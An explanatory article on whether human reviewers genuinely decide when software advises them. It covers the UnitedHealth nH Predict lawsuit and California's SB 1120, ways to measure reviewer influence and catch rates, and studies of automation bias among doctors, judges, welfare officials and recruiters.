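Some laws go further and reserve a decision for a professional. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI when they review claims but forbids the software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software can still approve care on its own, so the law requires human review only for the decisions that could harm patients most.

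The requirement to consider individual circumstances matters because a doctor can deny claims without reading them. A complaint against the insurer Cigna alleges that a system let its doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. A doctor formally made each of those decisions. If the allegation is true, the same practice would seem to violate SB 1120, though a regulator would need records of how the doctors worked to prove it.

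The best-known case of this kind concerns UnitedHealth and the program nH Predict. It involves Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the federal health coverage that mainly serves older Americans. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

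nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long they will need care. Lokken's estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment, and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from them. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, cites internal documents that set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the program's projection. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is about five hours. If the company applied the target to individual patients, its staff had little freedom to disagree.

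UnitedHealth Group denies the central claim. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. According to the memorandum, care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

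Even if all of this is true, the program could still affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth says coordinators also use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing a patient's need for care. Suppose the program predicts a stay of 17 days, and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17 instead of day 25. A physician might then honestly find that the patient no longer qualifies, eight days before the review would otherwise have taken place. The company replies that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway and that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule. The documents might show how often coordinators depart from the program's dates.

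The figures people usually quote against the program are less informative. The complaint alleges that patients won more than 90 per cent of their appeals, which many posts online have turned into a "90 per cent error rate". But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, with the other 9,980 denials never reviewed on appeal. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Potter also reports that patients won over 80 per cent of appeals across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, so a high reversal rate doesn't show that software was responsible.

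A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict in 2019. That is more suggestive, but naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the program, took over the reviews at the same time. New reviewers or stricter instructions could have caused some of the increase.

A state law like SB 1120 would probably not have helped these patients, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of their seven claims for this reason. It allowed the other two to proceed because they depended on UnitedHealthcare's own insurance documents, in which the company told customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. A promise that people will decide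 can therefore become a contract term that customers can try to enforce, even where no statute requires a human decision.

The patients' theory of damages follows from this. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that customers overpaid for their insurance because they paid for human review and didn't get it. On this theory, a customer could lose money even if a doctor would have denied the same claim. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that customers can't challenge prices filed with a regulator, but the patients say it raised this defence too late.

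The court has given the patients access to much of the evidence they would need. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff. The company doesn't have to disclose the source code. That is sensible in a dispute over who decided, because the code would show how the program estimates a stay but not what happened to a coordinator who ignored the estimate.

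No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected customers, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

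## How can one test whether the person or the machine decided?

The documents that UnitedHealth must produce may show whether a care coordinator could safely ignore nH Predict's estimate, but they are unlikely to show what would have happened to a patient if the program had estimated 25 days instead of 17. To find that out, someone would have to change the estimate and see what the staff did. Regulators tend to start by inspecting the conditions in which reviewers work, because that is much easier.

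### Checking the conditions of review

An inspector at the housing agency could ask how long officials have for each claim and whether they can open the payslips the score is based on. She could also ask whether they may pay a claim marked "refuse" without a manager's approval, and whether anyone has taught them where the software goes wrong.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applies similar tests. It already expected reviewers to have authority and competence. Its 2026 draft guidance also requires them to understand the system's limits and to review the decision about each person before it takes effect, according to *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unexamined. The ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, adds that reviewers need a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence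 senior managers.

Time is the easiest condition to check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, compares the time available for a review with the time a competent reviewer needs. If a careful reading of a housing claim takes 15 minutes, an official can review 32 in an eight-hour day, so one who handles 400 can't be reading all of them carefully.

Tom Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) proposes three broader tests: controllability, authority and contestability. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a British government department but was writing in a personal capacity. Without all three, a human in the loop can hide that an organisation has in effect handed the decision to a machine. Controllability depends on the whole system around the reviewer, not on an override button. It requires that the right information reaches the reviewer, that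 there is time to act on it, and that people understand how the system fails. Authority means reviewers have genuine permission to act on their own judgment. Contestability means the person affected by the decision knows that AI played a part, understands enough to challenge it, and has an effective route for doing so.

Other lists often omit the claimant. Universiteit Leiden (2026) describes a chapter by Melanie Fink that groups the AI Act's oversight requirements under the overseer's authority, comprehension and working environment. An agency could do well on all three and still send claimants letters that never mention the software.

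An agency can also meet every condition on both lists even if nobody thinks about the claims. Suppose it cuts the load to 32 claims a day, which allows 15 minutes for each, trains its officials, opens the files to them, promises not to penalise disagreement and sets up a good appeals process. An official can still sign each refusal after 30 seconds and spend the rest of the time on something else. A more diligent colleague might read the whole file, but only for evidence that supports the mark on the screen. Because the conditions describe what officials can do, failing one is strong evidence against the agency, but meeting them all shows only that a real review was possible.

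### What the override rate hides

The obvious measure of what reviewers do in practice is the *override rate*, the share of a machine's recommendations that they do not follow. An official who departs from 4 of 400 recommendations has an override rate of 1 per cent.

The same override rate can result from excellent or useless review. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations in each of two offices, and 10 are wrong in each. In the first office, the official finds and corrects those 10. In the second, the official changes 10 recommendations at random and approves the rest, probably missing all the errors and making 10 correct results wrong. Both officials have an override rate of 1 per cent, but the first office ends up with no errors and the second with about 20.

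*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and holds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. A lack of overrides is a reasonable warning sign over a long period, but the test can be unfair over a short one. If the machine errs once in 1,000 claims, an attentive official has about an 82 per cent chance of meeting no errors in the first 200. The comparison also can't expose an official who overrides decisions on a whim, but exactly as often as the machine errs.

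According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the software and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. If both were true, their decisions might count as solely automated.

A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns. For example, Sterz and colleagues' imagined racist overseer of university admissions would have a high override rate.

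An overall override rate can also average together one person's careful and careless reviews. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment software, describes a manager who sees candidates marked green, amber or red. The manager reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Suppose there are 20 green candidates, 30 amber and 50 red. If the manager rejects 10 of the green candidates after reading their answers and follows the software on everyone else, the overall override rate is 10 per cent, which looks healthy, but the rate for red candidates is zero. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. An organisation should therefore at least calculate separate rates for favourable and unfavourable recommendations.

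Recorded reasons help to interpret the numbers. In its toolkit, the ICO asks for a log of overrides with the reason for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers also document why they agree, and that organisations audit a sample of those agreements. For example, a senior official could take 200 claims that were refused on the software's recommendation and decide them afresh without seeing that recommendation. If she would have paid 30 of them, the agency has reason to investigate, though it should first find out how often two officials disagree when neither has seen a recommendation.

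### Planting errors and counting those caught

A more direct test is to put known mistakes in front of reviewers. The agency could take closed claims from people who were entitled to the benefit, mark them "refuse", and mix them into an official's normal work. The ICO's toolkit lists a version of this, called "mystery shopping", as an optional measure. The organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

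The simplest result is the *catch rate*:

*catch rate = planted errors corrected ÷ planted errors shown*

This rewards suspicion, since an official who rejects every recommendation catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which designs tests of how well people work with AI, therefore also counts *false alarms*, the correct statements that a person wrongly changes. It combines the two rates using signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone distinguishes a signal from noise:

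*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 0.84 for 80 per cent and about −2.05 for 2 per cent. A *d′* of 0 means the person can't tell right from wrong at all.

Suppose two officials each catch 8 errors out of 10, but one wrongly changes 2 per cent of the correct recommendations and the other 50 per cent. Their *d′* scores are about 2.9 and 0.8, so the first is much better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, despite having the same catch rate.

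If an official catches all 10 errors in a small test, *z* becomes infinite, so *Measuring the Human Contribution* adds half an error to the number caught and one to the number shown, which makes the rate 10.5 out of 11, or about 95 per cent. Chance also has a large effect in a test this small. An official who catches 8 out of 10 might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 45 and 97 per cent, so an agency that wants to judge individuals needs to plant many more than 10 errors.

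A recent experiment did something similar by making a whole system fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. As the researchers reduced the AI's reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. There were only two possible answers, and the AI's was always wrong in the final stage, so the physicians must have accepted about 42 per cent of its mistakes. Only 6 physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

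It was a laboratory task, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so completely. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture in the last stage, which must have made it harder for the physicians to trust their own ears. A low catch rate therefore doesn't show why people missed the errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists several reasons why people miss a warning sign, including poorly designed screens, too little viewing time, and poor attention, motivation and training. The agency would need to know which of these caused the misses before it replaced its officials.

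### Changing only the recommendation

Planted errors measure how well people review. To measure how much the machine decides, the agency has to change the recommendation and keep everything else the same. It would take a set of closed claims and randomly mark each one "refuse" for half of the officials and "pay" for the other half. No official should see the same claim twice, since they might remember it. The *influence of the advice* is then:

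*influence = P(refuse | advised to refuse) − P(refuse | advised to approve)*

*P* stands for the probability of what comes before the vertical line, given what comes after it. A result of 0 means the recommendation has no influence, and 1 means it completely determines the outcome. The officials who refuse 90 per cent of claims marked "refuse" and 20 per cent of the same claims marked "pay" score 0.7. With 200 reviews under each marking, that figure would have a margin of error of about 0.07.

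This test works without knowing which claimants were entitled. It also works when officials misjudge their own independence, as the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis may have done when he said that the scores had made no difference. A court could also use it to measure how strongly a lender "draws" on a credit score, though the SCHUFA ruling sets no minimum figure.

Like the override rate, the average influence needs to be broken down, because an average of 0.7 could mean 0.4 on clear claims and 1 on an equal number of doubtful ones. The software would then completely determine the outcome for the people who most need someone to think about their claim.

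Adding a third group of officials who see no recommendation would improve the test further, because advice can have effects that don't depend on what it recommends. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) includes an experiment with 876 people, some of whom automatically saw advice from an AI. Those who saw it withheld judgment 33 percentage points less often. Their accuracy was 20 points lower when nothing was at stake and about 13 points lower when something was. At the housing agency, a mark of either "refuse" or "pay" might discourage officials from writing to the claimant for more information, and comparing only those two groups would miss that.

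For numerical judgments, psychologists who study advice often use a measure called *weight of advice*:

*weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)*

Suppose a loan officer first puts an applicant's chance of default at 10 per cent, sees that the software's estimate is 30 per cent and settles on 15. She has moved 5 points out of a possible 20, so the weight is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had ignored the software and 1 if she had adopted its estimate.

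The measure requires her to record a judgment before she sees the advice, and doing so may make her more attached to her own view. It is undefined when she and the software agree from the start, because the denominator is then zero. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that all the bank's officers move halfway toward the software's advice, or that half of them copy it while the others ignore it.

### When does following advice help?

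Whether a high influence is good or bad depends on how often the software is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore distinguishes *over-reliance*, which means accepting incorrect advice, from *under-reliance*, which means rejecting correct advice. People rely on advice appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, turn this into a model that predicts how often an advised person will be right. It applies to questions with two possible answers and needs four numbers:

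- *p* is the chance that the person would be right alone.
- *m* is the chance that the machine is right.
- *a* is the chance that a person who disagrees with the machine accepts its advice when the advice is right.
- *b* is the chance that such a person accepts its advice when the advice is wrong.

The model assumes that people keep their answer when the machine agrees with it, and that people and machines make their errors independently. The advised person's accuracy is then:

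*accuracy = pm + p(1 − m)(1 − b) + (1 − p)ma*

The three terms cover cases where both are right, where only the person is right and rejects the advice, and where only the machine is right and the person accepts the advice.

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, an official judges 70 correctly and software judges 80 correctly. Both are right on 56 claims, only the official on 14, only the software on 24, and neither on 6. How the official treats the software's advice affects only the 38 claims on which they disagree.

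| How the official treats advice they disagree with | Accepts right advice (*a*) | Accepts wrong advice (*b*) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ignores it | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Always accepts it | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Accepts most of it indiscriminately | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Accepts it selectively | 90% | 20% | 88.8% |

The official who accepts 90 per cent of all advice makes the results slightly worse than the software's own, despite appearing to be a modest safeguard. The selective official does far better than an official or the software could alone. To improve on the software, an official has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones, which is hard when the software is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements.

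The model again shows how little the override rate reveals. The selective official overrides the software on 13.6 claims in 100. If another official overrode it equally often but chose at random which disagreements with it to act on, the final accuracy would be only about 76 per cent.

Berger and colleagues measure two sides of this behaviour separately. Discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, is *d′ = z(a) − z(b)*. Response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject advice, is *c = −½[z(a) + z(b)]*, which is negative for people who accept a lot of advice. The indiscriminate official has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of about −1.3, while the selective official has a *d′* of about 2.1 and a *c* of about −0.2. An agency could use these figures to choose a remedy. If officials can tell good advice from bad but are too reluctant to use it, telling them how accurate the software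 is may help. If they can't tell the difference, they need better evidence or training.

Berger and colleagues applied the model to real decisions and found that, on average, people who disagreed with an AI accepted its advice in 34 per cent of cases where it was right and 20 per cent where it was wrong. An official who did the same in the housing example would reach about 75 per cent accuracy, better than working alone but worse than the software. People in these studies therefore mostly kept their own answers rather than rubber-stamping the AI's. But many were volunteers on short online tasks, and most had already given an answer of their own, which an official with 400 claims to sign may never do.

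### Keeping the two judgments apart

Berger and colleagues propose an alternative in which people never see the machine's advice. In their *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. With people who are equally accurate, the formula is:

*accuracy = pm + p²(1 − m) + (1 − p)mp*

In the housing example this gives 82.6 per cent, better than the software but well short of the selective official.

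The researchers tested the idea on 10 existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers combined the judgments of people who had received no advice with the AI's in every possible pairing. They then compared the accuracy of these combinations with that of people who had received advice.

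The tree did better in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled improvement of 4.45 points. In four of the datasets, some participants had also received explanations of the AI's advice, under 16 different arrangements. The tree did better than 11 of these, roughly matched 2 and did worse than 3. All three worse results came from detecting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51 per cent of the time, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

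The tree gained because the second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where the AI was right, while advised people changed their minds in 34 per cent of such cases. The tree was worse at stopping errors, since the second person rejected wrong AI answers only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for advised people. But the AI was right in most disagreements, so at these rates the tree would gain about 8 right answers and lose about 4 in every 100 cases.

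The 47 per cent also shows that the assumption of independent errors is too optimistic, because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the machine, so the tree would probably score less than 82.6 per cent in a real housing office. These studies also didn't have anyone work as part of the tree. In an office, the second official would soon realise that every claim they received was disputed, and might treat the claims differently.

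Another objection is the extra work. People needed a tiebreaker in 20 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. At those rates, an agency with 400 claims a day would need 80 to 196 second reviews, on top of 400 first reviews in which the software saves no time. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled staff for the tiebreaks.

For its money, the agency would get a clear limit on the machine's influence. Someone has independently reached every answer the tree gives, because either the first person agreed with the machine or the second person chose between the two answers. If an unaided official would refuse a particular claim with probability *q*, the influence of the machine's vote on that claim is *2q(1 − q)*. This is highest, at 0.5, on claims that divide officials equally, and falls towards zero as officials approach unanimity. On a claim that nine officials in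 ten would refuse, it is 0.18.

Asking people to form a view before showing them the advice gives no such guarantee. Half of the heart-sound experiment used this order. Neely reports that in the final stage, physicians who had judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is only one experiment, and its final stage was odd, but it suggests that an independent first judgment may do little good if the same person can then revise it.

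### Where the tests run out

People who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual. An agency can reduce this effect by announcing that it plants errors, but not when or where. It must then ensure that no test result reaches a real claimant. Research on oversight has a similar problem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, so their results may not carry over to ordinary work.

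Testing is harder when errors are rare. If the software errs once in 1,000 claims, the agency would have to follow about 50,000 claims to observe 50 natural errors. It could instead plant 50 errors among 2,000 claims, but an official who meets a mistake every 40 claims has a reason to stay alert. At 400 claims a day, the same official would normally meet one every two and a half days. The test would therefore probably overstate the official's usual catch rate.

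Some decisions also lack a known right answer, or *ground truth*. The agency can establish that it used the wrong income figure, but an employer usually can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job, and people may disagree about what counts as a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses recruitment software that invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which indicates unfairness by the software provider's standard, yet inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. If the overseer accepts the list, it is hard to show whether the software swayed them or they hold a different view of fairness. The employer could still measure the recommendation's influence, but not a catch rate, *d′* or the accuracy of the final list.

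Even a perfect measure of influence would not assess the quality of the official's reasons. An official who decides by the claimant's surname scores 0, as does the loan officer who refused everyone from one district. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could really change outcomes, which requires someone to look at the reviewers' reasons.

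The agency could examine this by reversing the experiment, keeping the recommendation the same and changing the evidence. It would give every official the same claim marked "refuse", but only half of the files would include a recent payslip showing that the claimant is entitled. If 85 per cent of officials pay the claim when the payslip is there and 10 per cent pay when it isn't, they are responding to evidence that the software missed. If the figures are 12 and 10 per cent, they are hardly reading the file. The agency could also vary the claimant's surname, which should make no difference. It can't test every irrelevant fact, so someone would still have to read a sample of the claims, as *Just AI Governance* recommends, and judge whether the reasons for the decisions were good.

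## What do people do with machine advice in practice?

In tests like these, machine advice usually changes some of people's decisions but seldom all of them. People accept a lot of wrong advice and reject a lot of right advice, often in the same study. Which mistake is more common depends on how the advice is presented, how well the person would decide alone, and how hard or risky it is for them to disagree.

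### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

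Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average includes three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three.

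The trial compared bad advice with perfect advice, so it can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone. It does suggest that a training course isn't enough protection. Experience doesn't seem to be enough either, judging by an older study of mammograms that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

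Doctors did better in a more recent study. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology on 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites medical sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They switched to CORA's answer 64 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own 65 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

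The citations made a large difference to both figures:

| | Doctor thought a source supported CORA's answer | Doctor saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 | 2 of 25 |

A doctor who reads the sources before changing an answer isn't rubber-stamping, and it is doubtful whether this even counts as automation bias, since the evidence on the screen seemed to support the machine's answer. A reviewer can therefore do roughly what the regulators ask and still be misled. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so misleading sources may have accompanied harder questions. The study also had no group that took a second look without CORA.

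### Are people and machines better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, were more promising. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

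Those experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier. As models improve, more tasks fall into the second group, and medical trials already show the pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the reasoning of 50 doctors, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In the 2025 trial, GPT-4 helped doctors manage patients better, but they took longer. In the 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Doctors with AI didn't reliably beat the AI alone in either trial.

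The CORA study fits this pattern too. Its figures imply that, on the questions that three doctors rated, CORA alone was right about 87.5 per cent of the time, roughly five percentage points more than the doctors with its help. The doctors did worse because they rejected too much of its good advice.

These trials are not enough to conclude that hospitals should leave diagnosis to software, because in most of them the doctor and the model work from the same written case. The loan officer who improved on better software had information it lacked. A written case removes that advantage and leaves out the work of learning the relevant facts from a frightened patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, and that few researchers have tested AI support during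 a live consultation.

### Do overseers correct discrimination?

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with or without help from a simulated AI. The candidates for the 16 different jobs were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Participants with no AI, or with a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. Those with a severely biased AI followed its suggestions about 90 per cent of the time, HR Dive reports.

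The AI influenced participants very strongly, but because the candidates were equally qualified, participants could not tell from any single application that the AI was wrong. They could have noticed the bias only as a pattern across many choices, and an employer is better placed to look for that than a recruiter filling one vacancy.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment that gave professionals more reason to think for themselves. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports on 1,411 participants who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The fieldwork took place in 2023 and used a much simpler kind of AI than a language model.

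Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well. One group had no AI. Another had a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, and a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

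The warning did not change how often participants followed the AI's advice. With either AI, they chose the applicant it rated higher only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the gap between the ratings was large. Choosing at random would have given 50 per cent. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI's advice every time.

Even so, the AI changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. They therefore ignored most of the useful advice but adopted some of the AI's discrimination. Their own preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it.

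Thirteen participants later gave interviews or joined workshops. They tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. It recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which few employers seem to do. However, the experiment involved payments of about €5, and a recruiter who has to work with the person she hires may be more attentive.

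### Officials who can change the result

The best-known figures on welfare officials are older and come from Poland, where job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. The group determined what help a person could apply for, and the third group, with about 30 per cent of people, got very little. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, describe the software's official role as advising caseworkers. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics in which clerks changed the result in just under 1 case in 100. Most clerks lacked time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

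The software was probably less dominant than the figure suggests, because the clerks also supplied much of its data. When they asked someone about the main obstacle to finding work, they had to match the reply to one of 22 options. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised them to hide these options from the interviewee. A clerk who wanted someone in the second group could choose the answers that led there, without having to override the software. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer in effect decided, while elsewhere it was one part of a broader assessment, and staff sometimes adjusted the outcome to suit the unemployed person.

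Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that researchers have paid too much attention to the mental limits of individual caseworkers. Policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also shaped how well Polish staff could oversee the system. That seems right, since a clerk may agree with the system only because her manager punishes disagreement. The government dropped the system after Poland's constitutional court objected to its legal basis because the government, rather than parliament, had decided what data it could use.

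Officials may also follow advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

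Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study is often cited as evidence that officials follow advice when it fits their prejudices. That pattern appeared in an earlier experiment but not in the third, the one with actual officials (1,345 civil servants). The researchers suggest that the officials were more alert after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm when they wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. They may be right, but the earlier result could also have been a fluke.

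### Judges who see a risk score

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) examined what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but still used a great deal of discretion. They were often lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tends to rate as high-risk because of their age. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

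Some of the judges' departures from the tool were probably deliberate and reasonable. Many people think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and a score that predicts reoffending doesn't measure blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but sent more young people to prison. Whether the judges should have followed it more closely therefore depends on how much weight sentences should give to blame and how much to the risk of reoffending.

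A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, took place at an earlier stage, when a judge sets the terms for releasing someone after arrest. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analysed about 1,900 cases. In roughly half, the judge received a score for the risk that the person would miss court or commit a new crime. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

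A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others found that the algorithm's recommendations, followed alone, would generally have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, so it was sensible to ignore much of the advice. Both results come from a single county, and researchers can't observe what people kept in jail would have done if released.

### Attention and skill

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older study of recruitment, Dell'Acqua found that people may stop paying attention when the AI seems very good, so a firm might get better results from a somewhat weaker AI.

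Advice can make decisions worse even when people aren't lazy or biased. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who reasons perfectly but for whom gathering information takes effort. In one of their examples, a patient may have a mild condition that treatment helps a little, a severe one that it helps a lot, or one that it makes worse. Without advice, the doctor orders a test. With advice, she may feel sure enough to skip it, even though the test would have told her more than the advice did. Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible conditions, but it can when there are three. Improving the advice may make decisions worse before it makes them better. These are mathematical results, not evidence about real doctors, but they suggest that telling people to trust advice less won't always help.

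People who use machine advice may lose skill as well as attention. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

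The examinations were not randomly assigned, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If AI caused the fall, working with AI would weaken the skill that doctors need to catch its mistakes.

### Advice that argues back

Unlike a risk score, a chatbot can answer objections. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

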